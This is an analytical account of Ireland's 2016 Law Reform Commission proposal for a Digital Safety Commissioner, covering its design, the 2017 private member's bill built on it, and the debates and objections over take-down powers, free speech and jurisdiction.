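# Ireland's Digital Safety Commissioner: the Law Reform Commission's 2016 proposal and how it led to Coimisiún na Meán

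## Online harm in Ireland before 2016 and the options the Law Reform Commission considered

In September 2016 Ireland's Law Reform Commission proposed a new public office, the Digital Safety Commissioner. A person who had asked a website to remove harmful material about them, without success, could have appealed to this office, which could then have directed the company to take the material down. Ireland never set the office up under that name, but the proposal began a series of bills that led to Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator established on 15 March 2023. One of its five commissioners is an Online Safety Commissioner, according to gov.ie's *Online Safety*. Much of the debate in the intervening years was about whether a regulator should rule on individual complaints about single posts or practise systemic regulation, which means supervising how platforms handle complaints in general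 and leaving decisions about each post to them.

The Law Reform Commission, an independent body set up by a 1975 Act, reviews the law and makes non-binding recommendations for change. It proposed a Digital Safety Commissioner in *Harmful Communications and Digital Safety* (2016), a report with 32 recommendations and a draft bill. It left the funding and staffing of any new office to the government and the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. In *Ireland*, a post on a media law blog, O'Dell (2016) considered the Commissioner the most important recommendation. The government started instead with the report's criminal law proposals, and in December 2016 the Minister for Justice announced that her department would draft a bill on them, according to the proceedings of the Oireachtas (2017).

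### What a person could do before 2016

The obvious first step for someone harmed online was to complain to the platform. By 2016 the large social media companies had rules against harassment, serious threats and fake profiles, a button for reporting breaches, and staff who reviewed the reports. The companies set these rules themselves and could change them without answering to anyone. Facebook, Twitter and Google did not explicitly ban sharing intimate images without consent until 2015. EU law added little pressure. The eCommerce Directive of 2000 gave broad immunity to companies that carried users' material, and the Law Reform Commission found the directive unclear on notice and take-down (removal by the service that carries the material).

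It was hard to tell whether the platforms' system worked, because the companies did not publish how many reports of abuse they received or how many people they employed to handle them, so the Commission had to rely on what people told it. Gardaí, the Irish police, said the platforms responded very quickly to child abuse images and threats to life. The companies said their response times had improved since 2014. Teenagers said it was very difficult to get anything removed. These accounts could all be true, since a company might handle the most serious reports quickly but take much longer to remove a humiliating photograph.

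A victim could also sue. The Defamation Act 2009 covered statements published by any means, and the High Court had recognised a claim for breach of the constitutional right to privacy. Plaintiffs in such cases usually want the material removed more than they want damages, so they ask for an injunction. But copies can spread to websites the defendant does not control. In *Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2010), a man under a court order to remove material said he could not remove it from such websites. If the poster was anonymous, the victim first needed a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a company disclose who is behind an account. Only the High Court could grant these orders, and victims often needed two, one against the website and another against the telecoms company that could match an internet address to a customer.

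*McKeogh v Doe* shows how slow and expensive this could get. On 13 November 2011, a man got out of a taxi in Monkstown, Dublin, without paying. Video of him went up on YouTube, where an anonymous user wrongly identified him as Eoin McKeogh, a student who was in Japan that day. McKeogh discovered this on 29 December, after returning to Ireland, according to High Court judge Michael Peart's (2012) judgment in *Eoin Mckeogh v John Doe 1 (User Name Daithii4U) and Others*. Within weeks he had interim orders. The court told sites such as YouTube and Google to remove the video and identify the users who had defamed him, according to WILMap's *McKeogh v Doe*, an entry in a Stanford University database.

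The abuse and the press coverage continued anyway, and in January 2012 Peart ruled that newspapers could name McKeogh when they reported the case. The case was still in court sixteen months later, when McKeogh was "close to securing" an order for the permanent, worldwide removal of the video, according to Newstalk's *DCU student wrongly branded in YouTube video wins High Court case* (2013). The Irish Examiner's *Judge gives internet giants one month to permanently remove defamatory video clip* reported that Peart gave the companies a month to arrange this. In July 2014 the press reported that McKeogh faced a legal bill of more than €1 million.

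All this happened even though the accusation was plainly false. Still, *McKeogh* is better evidence of delay and cost than of the need for a new regulator. Part of the harm came from newspapers that the court allowed to name him, and getting YouTube to act faster would not have prevented that.

Complaining to the Data Protection Commissioner was much cheaper. Under the Data Protection Acts of 1988 and 2003, a person could ask whoever controlled their personal data, including photographs and videos, to correct or erase it, and could complain to the Commissioner if the controller refused. Digital Rights Ireland (2015), a campaign group, pointed out that the law allowed 40 days for erasure, and that a post would often have gone viral by then. To get compensation, the person had to prove actual damage. The Commissioner's office was small, and its staff told the Law Reform Commission that serious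 cases should be dealt with under criminal law. The Commission concluded that data protection law worked for milder cases, where the victim mainly wanted the material removed, but that it could not be the only remedy.

### The Office for Internet Safety and the 2014 advisory group

Ireland already had an Office for Internet Safety, which opened in March 2008 within the Department of Justice. According to the proceedings of the Oireachtas (2013), it focused particularly on combating child abuse images. The public could report suspected illegal content through its hotline.ie service, which did not cover cruel but legal posts.

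In 2013 a parliamentary committee found gaps in the law on harmful internet content, and that December the communications minister, Pat Rabbitte, appointed the Internet Content Governance Advisory Group. Its public consultation drew 59 responses, according to MerrionStreet, a government news site. The group's chair published its findings in *Report of the Internet Content Governance Advisory Group* (O'Neill, 2014). Most of the 30 recommendations were about education, awareness and coordination between departments, including a national council for child internet safety. The group also recommended extending the offence of sending menacing or grossly offensive messages by phone to cover electronic communications, and reviewing the court rules on disclosure. It left wider law reform to the Law Reform Commission and did not recommend creating a regulator to hear complaints about posts.

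A cross-departmental group began work on implementation in July 2014, but progress was slow. In November 2015, the responsible minister promised proposals "over the coming weeks" (Oireachtas, 2015). In September 2016, the Law Reform Commission understood that the officials were still preparing a document for the government.

The Commission suggested that the Office for Internet Safety might become the Digital Safety Commissioner, and argued that this would fit the "enlarged role" the advisory group had recommended for it. This is an odd reading of the 2014 report, because O'Neill and the other members wanted the office to deal only with law enforcement and illegal content, and were open to reducing it to an administrative function. A Digital Safety Commissioner would have dealt with plenty of material that was harmful but not criminal. The office later changed as the advisory group had suggested.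 According to gov.ie's *Cybercrime*, the Department of Justice has since absorbed its functions into a Cybercrime Division that concentrates on law enforcement and illegal content.

### What the Commission asked and what people answered

The Law Reform Commission opened its consultation in November 2014 with its *Issues Paper on Cyber-crime affecting personal safety, privacy and reputation including cyber-bullying* (2014). Most of the paper was about criminal offences, but in Question 5(c) the Commission asked whether complaints should go to a specialist body offering "non-court, fast yet enforceable remedies". A public seminar followed in Dublin on 22 April 2015. In her *Welcome address* (2015), Finola Flanagan, the commissioner who coordinated the project, said that law of any kind was "not a complete answer" and that education and the regulation of industry mattered too.

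A year later, on 27 and 28 April 2016, the Commission and the Department of Children and Youth Affairs held two workshops with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Thirty-six attended on the first day and 34 on the second, most of them from Comhairle na nÓg, the local youth councils. They wanted better teaching about online safety and an easier way to get content removed. Very few of them had ever had anything taken down, so their view that removal was very difficult was mostly an impression.

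Most respondents to the issues paper supported a specialist body. They argued that it would spare victims a slow and costly civil case or a distressing criminal one, and that more might then come forward. It also seemed better suited to disputes between young people, for whom prosecution is often inappropriate. The Law Library's *Submission to the Law Reform Commission* (2015) favoured such a body for suitable cases, particularly for getting take-down orders quickly, provided that freedom of expression was adequately protected.

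Even supporters of the new body worried about its funding. One thought it could end up under-resourced, a criticism already made of the Data Protection Commissioner. An opponent preferred to spend the money on teaching young people about their responsibilities online, and suggested that a cheap civil restraining order from the District Court might make the body unnecessary.

Others objected on principle that these were matters for a court. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, took this position in its response, *Issues Paper on Cyber-crime Affecting Personal Safety, Privacy and Reputation Including Cyber-bullying* (2015), which has the same title as the Commission's paper. It accepted that a specialist body might be expedient but thought that courts were better at securing due process and deciding questions of fact. Digital Rights Ireland doubted that such a body would even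 be faster. It argued that people who post maliciously are unlikely to stop without a court order, so a complaint to another body would only prolong the process. It added that other countries would see a non-court body as proof that Ireland gave privacy and data protection "secondary status".

A malicious poster may well ignore an official letter, but a platform has assets and a reputation to protect, and it can delete a post without the poster's agreement. The point about malicious posters is therefore weak against a body that deals with platforms. The Law Society's concern about due process still applies to such a body and is, if anything, stronger, because the poster may lose the post without being heard.

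The Law Reform Commission described only one foreign scheme in its discussion of question 5(c), a New Zealand bill built around mediation. The Law Society and Law Library submissions date from February 2015, and Digital Rights Ireland's dates from March, the month in which Australia passed the law that the Commission later copied. Respondents who wrote that early were judging the general idea of a specialist body, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they wanted the Australian version.

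### New Zealand or Australia

By 2016 the Commission could compare two foreign Acts, both from 2015. Each brought an outside body into disputes over individual posts, so the Commission was comparing two ways of handling single complaints, not models of purely systemic regulation.

New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act sent complainants first to an approved agency. NetSafe, a non-profit group that promotes online safety, was appointed to that role in May 2016. It could advise, negotiate, mediate and persuade, but it could not issue orders. If it failed, the complainant could apply to the District Court, which could order the author or the host to remove the material, publish a correction or allow a right of reply. The court could also order the author to apologise or the host to identify an anonymous author, and disobeying an order was a crime.

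Hosts in New Zealand got legal protection if they followed a set procedure. The host passed the complaint to the author, who had 48 hours to respond. If the author objected, the post stayed up and the complainant had to go to the agency or the court. If the author did not reply, or the host could not find them, the host had to take the post down.

Australia's Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act created a single office, the Children's eSafety Commissioner. It dealt with material that an ordinary reasonable person would conclude was meant to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate a child. As the Law Reform Commission described it, the scheme put social media services into two tiers:

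- A service could apply for tier 1 if its terms banned cyberbullying, it ran a complaints scheme and it named a contact person. The eSafety Commissioner then sent it requests to remove material. If it had not complied after 48 hours it got a formal notice, and if it ignored that, the Commissioner would say so publicly.
- A service that did not apply for tier 1, did not qualify or lost its place went into tier 2. It got formal notices from the start, and faced a fine if the material was still up after 48 hours.

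The eSafety Commissioner could also tell the person who had posted the material to remove it or apologise. Chris Berg and Simon Breheny of the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, had criticised this kind of scheme in 2014 as a threat to free speech. They argued that adults often misread what happens within a group of children, and that official pressure might push bullying onto sites with fewer controls.

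The Commission chose the Australian model for two reasons. First, it thought one body would be more efficient than an agency followed by a court, since mediation takes time and NetSafe had no power to get a post disabled during the talks. Second, the Australian scheme let companies opt in and cooperate. The Commission relied on the eSafety office's report on its first six months, to December 2015, in which the office said it had helped to resolve 92 complaints of serious cyberbullying and took eight hours to get serious content removed. In January 2016 the office told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had not yet needed its formal powers to remove content.

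This is thin evidence for a new national regulator. It is the office's own account of its work, covering six months and 92 complaints, or about one every two days. The Commission's report is also inconsistent about the eight-hour figure, giving it first as the turnaround for "serious content" and later as an average for all complaints. The unused powers suggest that the companies were cooperating, but they also mean that nobody had yet seen what happened when a company refused. New Zealand had no record to compare, because its civil provisions were not yet in force and NetSafe expected to start only in November 2016, two months after the Commission reported. The Commission's fear that the New Zealand route would be slow may have been right, but it was a prediction from the text of the Act that the Commission could not check.

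The Law Reform Commission's biggest departure from the Australian scheme, which protected only children, was its proposal to cover adults too, on the ground that all victims need harmful content removed quickly. Adults do need quick removal, but when one adult accuses another of something online, someone has to work out whether the accusation is true and whether the public has an interest in hearing it, and eight hours is not long for that. The Australian parliamentary inquiry was more cautious, recommending in 2016 that the government consider take-down notices for adults only where intimate images had been shared without consent. In those cases, the regulator would mainly need to establish whether the person in the picture had agreed.

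## The office the Law Reform Commission designed in 2016

The Law Reform Commission recommended three levels of response to harmful communications: education first, civil law and regulatory oversight where education failed, and criminal law only as a last resort for the most serious harm. It reasoned that prosecuting everyone who causes harm online would be impossible and undesirable, because people post on impulse and in huge volumes, and many of those responsible are children. The Digital Safety Commissioner would have belonged to the second level but also done much of the education work.

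The criminal half of the report proposed two new offences covering intimate images taken or shared without consent, a separate offence of stalking, and updates to the existing offences of harassment and sending threatening messages. Four of the five would carry up to seven years in prison, and the fifth, which required no intent to cause harm, would carry up to six months.

Victims could also have asked the Circuit Court, which is cheaper than the High Court, for a civil restraining order against whoever posted the material, even if nobody had been prosecuted. A single court order could have made both a website and a telecoms company disclose who was behind an account. The Commissioner would have dealt only with companies and, unlike Australia's commissioner, could not have told posters to delete anything.

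### Appointment, functions and reach

Under section 18 of the draft bill, the Minister for Justice would have appointed "a suitably qualified person" as Commissioner, with the consent of the ministers for children and for communications. The draft set no term of office and no rules on dismissal, because the Commission left these to the politicians, along with funding, staffing and the office's final home. Leaving out job security was harder to justify than leaving out a budget, because the Commissioner would have heard complaints from any adult, including politicians unhappy with what people wrote about them.

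Much of the Commissioner's job under section 19 was promotional. The Commissioner would have supported research, published reports, coordinated government departments and helped the Ombudsman for Children, which promotes children's rights, to produce guidance for schools. One respondent to the consultation had suggested that the Ombudsman should also protect children from harmful posts, since it already had an investigative function. The Commission preferred to keep complaints from children and adults together under the new Commissioner, whose other main task was to oversee how companies took material down.

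The proposal applied to "digital service undertakings", which section 2 defined very broadly as anyone who provided a digital or online service by any means. Its examples included telecoms companies, internet service providers, search engines and social media sites. An undertaking could be an individual and did not have to make a profit. Read literally, the definition would have required a volunteer running a football club's message board to name a digital safety officer. It also covered companies with little control over individual posts, such as telecoms companies, which cannot normally delete a single comment from somebody else's website.

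Section 26 set the territorial limits. The person affected had to be an Irish citizen, living anywhere, or someone whose main home had been in Ireland for the previous 12 months. The Commissioner could act if an undertaking established in Ireland had any control over the service. If the undertaking was foreign, the Commissioner could act only where an Irish court could have allowed someone to serve legal papers on it abroad, which courts do when a dispute is closely enough connected with Ireland.

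This gave the office more reach than Ireland's size would suggest, because many of the largest internet companies had a significant presence there. The Commission accepted that enforcement abroad would depend on foreign law, that American courts might refuse to enforce an order that conflicted with the First Amendment, and that an international agreement might be needed. The office would therefore have been most effective against big platforms that already had reporting systems, and least effective against foreign sites that had no assets in Ireland and did not want to cooperate.

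### The code, the standards and the certificate

The Commissioner would have had to publish a code of practice on take-down as soon as practicable after being appointed. Section 20 required the code to set time limits for responding to a complaint and for removing the material once a complaint had succeeded. The limits could vary by category, so the code might have allowed a few hours for an intimate image and several days for an insult. The Commission suggested no figures, leaving them to the Commissioner, who would have had to consult the public and the companies.

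Section 21 required every digital service undertaking to meet the National Digital Safety Standards. Each needed:

- terms of use that banned harmful digital communications, or an equivalent rule;
- a free complaints scheme through which users could ask for the removal of harmful material that broke those terms;
- a take-down procedure that followed the code, with time limits at least as strict;
- a digital safety officer whose contact details the Commissioner had.

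None of these standards required a company to decide a complaint correctly.

Under section 22, a company could have applied for a certificate that it complied with the code and the standards. The Commissioner would then have monitored the company from time to time and revoked the certificate after finding a breach.

### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Sligo finds a fake profile of herself on a social media site established in Ireland. It has her photograph, her employer's name and posts she never wrote. Suppose also that the code gives sites 48 hours to answer a complaint about a fake profile. The 48-hour figure is invented for this example, because the draft doesn't specify a number of hours.

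She reports the profile to the site at 9 a.m. on Monday, as she must before going to the Commissioner. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday she has heard nothing, so she appeals. The Commissioner investigates and considers submissions from her and the site. Because the site missed a time limit in the code, the Commissioner must uphold her appeal under section 23, revoke the site's certificate if it has one, and direct the site in writing to remove the profile "forthwith".

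If the site refuses, the case goes to the Circuit Court under section 24. The Commission recommended that the Commissioner "should be empowered to apply" for an injunction, but its draft bill used "shall apply", which would have left the Commissioner no choice. The draft gives the site no separate right of appeal, so the hearing is its chance to argue that it complied with the code and the standards. If the judge finds that it did not, the judge must order it to obey the direction. Ignoring that order would be criminal contempt of court.

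The scheme's only punishment was for contempt of court. The Commission thought a specific offence unnecessary, so a site could have missed every deadline, lost every appeal and still avoided a fine by removing the material once a judge ordered it to. Australia's scheme, by contrast, had fines for services in its second tier.

The site has 48 hours in this example, but the Commissioner and the court have no deadline. The profile can stay up while they consider the case, because the draft gave the Commissioner no power to order its interim removal. The Commission had criticised New Zealand's scheme for much the same weakness.

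### When the platform answers on time and refuses

In a second version of the case, the site replies on Tuesday morning, well within the limit. It has looked at the profile, considers it a parody and will leave it up.

The woman can still appeal, because section 23(1) allows an appeal whenever a company has not taken the material down. But under section 23(2) the Commissioner can uphold the appeal only if the company broke the code or the standards, and this site seems to have broken neither. It bans harmful material, has a free complaints scheme and a safety officer, and answered in time. The time limit for removing material applies only after a complaint has succeeded, and the site rejected hers. The Commissioner might therefore have to dismiss her appeal even while agreeing with her that the profile was harmful and that calling it a parody was absurd.

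The Commissioner might have been able to get around this by adding a rule that companies must remove certain kinds of material, since the list of things the code had to contain was not exhaustive. A company that wrongly refused to remove such material would then have breached the code. But the Law Reform Commission had described it as a code on take-down *procedure*, and a company could reasonably have argued that such a rule went beyond what the Oireachtas had authorised.

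It is hard to tell whether the Commission intended this gap. Its main discussion said users could go to the Commissioner if the content had not come down, which sounds like a review of the post itself. The executive summary said the Commissioner would step in when a company's procedure fell short of the statutory standards. The launch statement for the Law Reform Commission's *Report on Harmful Communications and Digital Safety* also described the appeal in this narrower way.

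The draft could also have led to the opposite mistake, the removal of a post that should have stayed up. If a customer posted an accurate account of a builder's bad work, the builder reported it as harmful, and the site took 50 hours to reply, the site would have broken the code. Once the Commissioner found that breach, section 23 would have required a direction to remove the post, without requiring the Commissioner to consider whether it deserved to come down. The customer's best protection was section 26, which limited the whole scheme to "harmful communications". A careful Commissioner would presumably have rejected the builder's appeal on that ground.

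Section 23 therefore combined individual complaints with systemic regulation. A person's complaint about a post started the process and could lead to an order to remove that post, but the Commissioner's decision depended on whether the company had followed its procedures.

### What counted as harmful

The extent of the customer's protection under section 26 would have depended on the meaning of "harmful". Section 2 defined "communication", "consent" and "intimate image", but the Commission's draft did not define "harmful" or "harmful digital communications". It repeatedly used the phrase "including the harmful communications referred to in sections 4 to 8", which are the five criminal offences. "Harmful" therefore covered anything within those offences, along with other material that the draft did not specify.

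In the first chapter of the report, the Commission limited its concern to material directed at or about a specific person, and left hate speech against groups to a separate reform. It described a spectrum from repeated messages meant to cause fear to posting embarrassing information. But later in the chapter it proposed to deal with hurtful or embarrassing comments through the Commissioner's work on promoting digital safety. That suggests education, so it is unclear whether a merely embarrassing post would have qualified for take-down.

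The Commission was much more careful about vague words in the criminal half. When it rewrote the offence of sending threatening messages, it dropped the words "grossly offensive" from the old law because a court might find them unconstitutionally vague. Looser language is more acceptable in a civil scheme because losing a post is far less serious than going to prison. Still, the Commission could have adapted the Australian Act's "ordinary reasonable person" test. Without such a test, the Commissioner would in practice have decided what the scheme covered, largely by choosing the categories in the code.

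### What a certificate was worth

Whenever an appeal against a company succeeded, section 23(3) required the Commissioner to revoke its certificate, regardless of the company's size or record. A platform that answered a million complaints on time and one late could have lost its certificate just as surely as one that ignored every complaint. The Commissioner could decide when a company might reapply, and could have softened the rule by letting it reapply the next day. Otherwise the largest platforms would probably have kept losing their certificates simply because they received the most complaints.

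They would not have lost much, though. A certificate meant only that the Commissioner had to presume compliance until someone proved otherwise. In the Sligo case, a record of when the woman complained and when the deadline passed would have been enough to rebut that presumption. The presumption would have been more useful to a company accused of running its whole complaints system badly, which is difficult for one user to prove.

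It is not clear why a company would have applied for a certificate. Companies had the same duties and faced the same appeals and injunctions with or without one, but section 22 provided for regular monitoring only of those that had one. A certificate might have brought good publicity. But although the Commission had chosen the Australian model partly because companies could opt in, its draft offered nothing like the gentler treatment that Australia gave tier 1 services.

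### Funding and the first reactions

Donncha O'Connell, a law professor and part-time member of the Commission, said in a radio interview covered in The Journal's *Report recommends that 'revenge porn' and 'upskirting' are made criminal offences* that the country would need "a completely resourced commissioner" and that "some nominal office" would not be good enough. In May 2017, the responsible minister was still considering whether the office was feasible and had no detailed estimate of its cost, according to Oireachtas proceedings.

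The same programme featured a woman, using the name Jane, whose former boyfriend had posted explicit images of her. Gardaí had asked the website to remove them, but the images soon reappeared. O'Connell was sure that monitoring a website after a first complaint would be one of the Commissioner's functions. The draft only weakly supports this view. A direction under section 23 covered "specified communications", so each new upload would apparently have needed a new complaint. Section 22 provided for monitoring how certified companies followed the code, which would have helped Jane only if the Commissioner had included a rule on repeat uploads in the code.

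Jane nevertheless called the report "absolutely amazing", and most of the early reaction was warm. Much of it concerned the new crimes. The Irish Times' *Revenge porn could be made criminal offence under proposal* led with them and covered the Commissioner afterwards. In *LRC report offers hope in war on trolls*, a column on a technology news site, Kitson wrote that Women's Aid and the Irish Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children also welcomed the report. The remarks Kitson quoted from them were about the harm women and children suffered and did not mention the proposed office.

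Kitson was more interested in the Commissioner, and thought that social networks would not have to deal with thousands of take-down requests a day because Ireland's population is small. The networks had not yet responded. The Labour senator Ivana Bacik (2016), in *SENATOR BACIK WELCOMES LAW REFORM COMMISSION RECOMMENDATIONS ON CYBERCRIME*, looked forward to an office that would act "on individual cases" and promised that Labour would bring its own proposals. Section 23 might have disappointed her, since it offered little to people whose complaints a platform had rejected by the deadline.

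O'Dell ranked the Commissioner first among the report's 32 recommendations and stressed the office's role in educating children and young people. O'Dell's post also quoted the most serious early criticism, by TJ McIntyre of University College Dublin and Digital Rights Ireland. McIntyre called the proposal "a censorship system" in which a body other than a court could order the removal of "harmful" material. McIntyre objected that the proposal neither defined "harmful" nor gave the person who posted the material a right to be heard, and expected it to breach the European Convention on Human Rights on procedural grounds alone.

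McIntyre was right about the draft, under which only the complainant and the company could make submissions to the Commissioner. If the company refused to comply, the judge would have heard only from the Commissioner and the company, and most companies would probably have deleted a stranger's post long before the case reached a judge. The Commission did want alleged posters to have a say before a court revealed their identities, a change McIntyre welcomed. It could also have given them a say before take-down, as New Zealand's law already did.

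## The Digital Safety Commissioner Bill 2017 and the objections to it

The Law Reform Commission put its new criminal offences and its Digital Safety Commissioner into one draft bill. An opposition bill of 25 January 2017 also covered both, but the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, never debated it, according to Oireachtas records. Of the two bills that got further, one covered the offences and the other covered the commissioner.

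Brendan Howlin, the leader of the Labour Party, introduced a bill covering the criminal half of the proposal on 16 May 2017. He supported the idea of a Commissioner but left it out. In the debate recorded in the Oireachtas' *Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Bill 2017*, he said he believed that a private member's bill, one from a member of parliament not acting for the government, could not create a state agency. His colleague Jan O'Sullivan later explained that the office would have cost public money, which might have got the whole bill disallowed. By the Oireachtas debate of 31 January 2018, Howlin had learned that other members had got similar proposals accepted. He said he would have included the Commissioner had he known, and suggested adding it later.

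In the same debate, O'Sullivan described a 17-year-old girl who had received more than 50 abusive messages a day and had twice attempted suicide. Someone had posted a video, falsely claiming it showed her, and she wanted it removed from the internet. Howlin's bill might have helped the state prosecute whoever posted it, but he had left out the half that contained the procedure for getting it taken down.

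The Minister for Justice did not oppose Howlin's bill, which was similar to one his own department was drafting, but said it needed many amendments. The bill became law in December 2020 as the Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020, which made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, even if the person sharing them did not intend to cause harm.

### What Ó Laoghaire copied and what he added

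Donnchadh Ó Laoghaire, of the opposition party Sinn Féin, introduced the Digital Safety Commissioner Bill on 30 November 2017. It had only 12 sections, most of them based on the 2016 draft, and kept that draft's take-down code, safety standards, certificates and appeals. In *Social media wars and the Digital Safety Commissioner Bill*, the lawyers McCarthy and Slevin thought that the standards and the certificate would cause the big technology companies little difficulty, and that the take-down procedure would have the greatest practical effect.

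Ó Laoghaire's main addition was an advisory committee. Half its members would have come from civil society, youth and children's groups, and some would have been young people themselves. He told the Oireachtas that they would alert the Commissioner to new platforms and trends.

In the 2016 draft, "harmful" had at least covered the five criminal offences in the same document. Ó Laoghaire's bill left those offences out, which made it even less clear what material the Commissioner could get taken down.

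### The debate of February 2018

The Dáil debated the bill on 22 February 2018, a few weeks after the case of Matthew Horan, a Dublin man who had used social media to collect images of children as young as nine. Several members had cited Horan in the debate on Howlin's bill as proof that the internet needed regulation. His case was a poor argument for a Digital Safety Commissioner, because the police handle crimes like his and a Commissioner who heard complaints about posts would have had little to do with them.

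Ó Laoghaire made a broader case, for a permanent statutory body rather than an office inside a government department, and he wanted it to protect adults as well as children. It would also deal with hate speech, which the Law Reform Commission had left to a separate reform. He argued that the certificates would help parents tell safe websites from unsafe ones, and warned against "a moral panic". He proposed combining systemic regulation with individual complaints. People could complain directly to the office, but he wanted the platforms' own procedures to be good enough that few would need to.

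He also said he was bringing the bill to keep the subject on the agenda, because the Taoiseach, Leo Varadkar, had been less enthusiastic than the communications minister, Denis Naughten. An opposition member said in the January debate that Naughten had supported the idea of a Commissioner before Christmas, but that Varadkar had then dismissed it during the recess.

In *Opening Statement by Minister for Communications Denis Naughten TD*, Naughten thanked Ó Laoghaire and said the government would not oppose the bill. He then listed so many faults that the government seemed to support little beyond the Commissioner's work on education, research and coordination. In a written answer that March, he called many of the bill's objectives "laudable" but said some of the proposed functions raised "serious legal and jurisdictional issues", according to the Oireachtas.

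The government had little to lose by letting the bill through. It had no majority in the Dáil, and shortly before Christmas it had failed to vote down another opposition bill about the internet. It could also stop a bill later, at Committee Stage, when members go through the text section by section.

### Pressure from two committees

On 29 March 2018, after a year of hearing evidence, the parliamentary committee on children and youth affairs called for a Digital Safety Commissioner with enough staff and money. RTÉ's *New laws proposed to tackle youth cyber safety concerns* reported that the committee also wanted a take-down procedure "underpinned by statutory powers" and a task force to advise the Commissioner. Unlike Ó Laoghaire's advisory committee, the task force would have had members from the social media and telecoms companies. The committee wanted the office set up without delay, according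 to The Irish Times' *Cyberbullying watchdog office should open without delay*.

The government did not create the office in its Action Plan for Online Safety, published that July. It promised only to work with the communications committee, which was now responsible for Ó Laoghaire's bill.

That summer the British Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* exposed serious failings in how Facebook reviewed content, including its handling of footage of an adult severely beating a three-year-old child. Facebook's representatives apologised to the communications committee on 1 August. The committee's chair, Hildegarde Naughton of the governing Fine Gael party, announced in *Social Media Cannot Regulate Itself Any Longer* (2018) that the committee would prioritise its scrutiny of the bill and write to the Taoiseach to say that such a law was needed in principle.

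The programme was good evidence that Facebook's moderation needed supervision, but weaker evidence for the bill's complaints procedure. Only an "affected person" could have started that procedure, so a viewer who was merely horrified by the footage probably could not have appealed, and the child could hardly have done so either. A regulator would have needed the power to examine how Facebook trained and instructed its moderators, whether or not anyone had complained about a particular video.

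### The objections and Ó Laoghaire's replies

The most detailed criticism came on 23 October 2018 in *The Digital Safety Commissioner Bill 2017*, a joint submission drafted by Belalba-Barreto (2018) for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, and CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. Two days later, Ó Laoghaire appeared before the committee. His opening statement, published by the Oireachtas, was mostly a reply to Naughten, whom Richard Bruton had just replaced as minister. Nearly all the objections applied equally to the 2016 draft, because they concerned provisions that Ó Laoghaire had copied from it.

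Everyone raised the lack of a clear definition of harmful communications. Naughten complained that the bill did not define any beyond those that the criminal law would cover. Niamh Sweeney of Facebook saw benefits in a single office to coordinate digital safety, but wanted a clear definition because the Commissioner's orders could limit free speech. Belalba-Barreto argued that under human rights law a restriction on speech must be precise enough for people to know what they may post. Section 5 of the bill required each company to ban harmful communications in its terms of use, so in practice each company could have defined the term differently.

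Ó Laoghaire conceded this point. He considered letting the Commissioner write the definition but decided that legal certainty required one in the bill. His working version covered:

- taking or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them;
- threatening, false, indecent or obscene messages to or about someone, if the sender meant to cause alarm, distress or harm or kept sending them;
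- persistent contact that seriously interfered with someone's privacy or caused them alarm, distress or harm.

This would have been much clearer, but it would also have made the office's remit much narrower. The list closely followed the criminal offences that the Law Reform Commission had proposed, but the Commission had wanted the Commissioner to deal with other harmful material too. The list also left out hate speech against groups, which Ó Laoghaire had promised in February to cover. The Commissioner would still have been useful for getting criminal material removed without waiting for a prosecution.

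Belalba-Barreto also objected that private companies would judge what people could say. The submission cited the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, who had written that public institutions should generally decide complex questions of fact and law. The bill allowed an appeal to a public body, but only by the person who wanted a post removed. Someone whose post had been wrongly deleted had no appeal or other remedy, and the company did not have to tell them about the deletion. Companies risked an order from the Commissioner if they left too much up but risked nothing by removing too much, so their safest course was to delete when in doubt.

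TJ McIntyre had made a similar complaint about the 2016 draft. Giving posters an appeal would have fixed much of the problem, but it would also have given the regulator more individual complaints to decide, because people could have asked for posts to be restored as well as removed. Ó Laoghaire accepted in general terms that free speech mattered, but his opening statement did not offer posters an appeal.

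The submission also warned that a crowd could use the complaints procedure to harass someone whose opinions it disliked, since the bill did not define "affected person". This worry was reasonable, because a site facing strict deadlines and thousands of complaints about one post might simply delete it. The submission's claim that the bill did not identify a legitimate aim was less convincing. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that protect the reputation or rights of others, which was fairly obviously the bill's purpose.

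Some of the practical objections would have been easy to address. The bill covered text messages, which a phone company cannot remove after delivering them. Like the 2016 draft, it also covered individuals who ran a blog or message board on their own. Exempting small services and private messages would have solved both problems.

The bill's reach abroad was harder to fix. Naughten said it was unclear how the courts' role would work when a company was based outside Ireland. Belalba-Barreto feared that if Ireland could order removals worldwide, more repressive governments could claim the same power. Ó Laoghaire replied that the provision was "not particularly radical" and matched existing court rules on disclosure orders against foreign companies. He was right about the procedure, but that did not solve the problem of enforcement abroad, which the Law Reform Commission had acknowledged.

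Naughten had also objected that the bill imposed duties on companies based in Ireland, but did not explain why this was a problem. Ó Laoghaire answered that this was the intention and that he wanted the office to have "teeth". He said it was up to ministers to resolve much of the overlap with other public bodies, since many of those bodies had no basis in statute. An opposition member said in the January debate that one of them, the Office for Internet Safety, had only two staff in October 2017.

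Like the 2016 draft, the bill set no term of office and no rules on dismissal. Belalba-Barreto objected that nothing guaranteed the Commissioner's independence. Ó Laoghaire wanted the office outside any department, but his bill would have let the Minister for Justice choose the Commissioner. At the hearing he agreed to make the communications minister responsible instead, but this would not have made the Commissioner any more independent.

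Naughten's remaining objection was that Ireland should wait for the European Union. The European Commission was due to propose its next steps on illegal content by May 2018, and the EU was revising its Audiovisual Media Services Directive to cover video-sharing platforms such as YouTube. Naughten therefore thought it could be "premature" for Ireland to impose its own statutory code. This was a better reason to coordinate the code with EU law than to drop it. The Commission's plans concerned illegal content and the directive concerned video, so neither would have helped the target of a cruel but legal written post.

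### How the bill stalled

On 19 February 2019 the communications committee was due to consider a first draft of its report on the bill, according to *Westminster report is wake-up call to social media firms* (Naughton, 2019). It is unclear whether the committee finished the report. An Oireachtas list of the committee's reports from 2018 and 2019 does not include one on the bill. The bill's page on parliament's website would not resolve this, because such pages do not record this kind of scrutiny, as Weeks (2024) noted in *The impact of Private Members' Bills on legislative and policy outcomes*, a study for parliament's research service.

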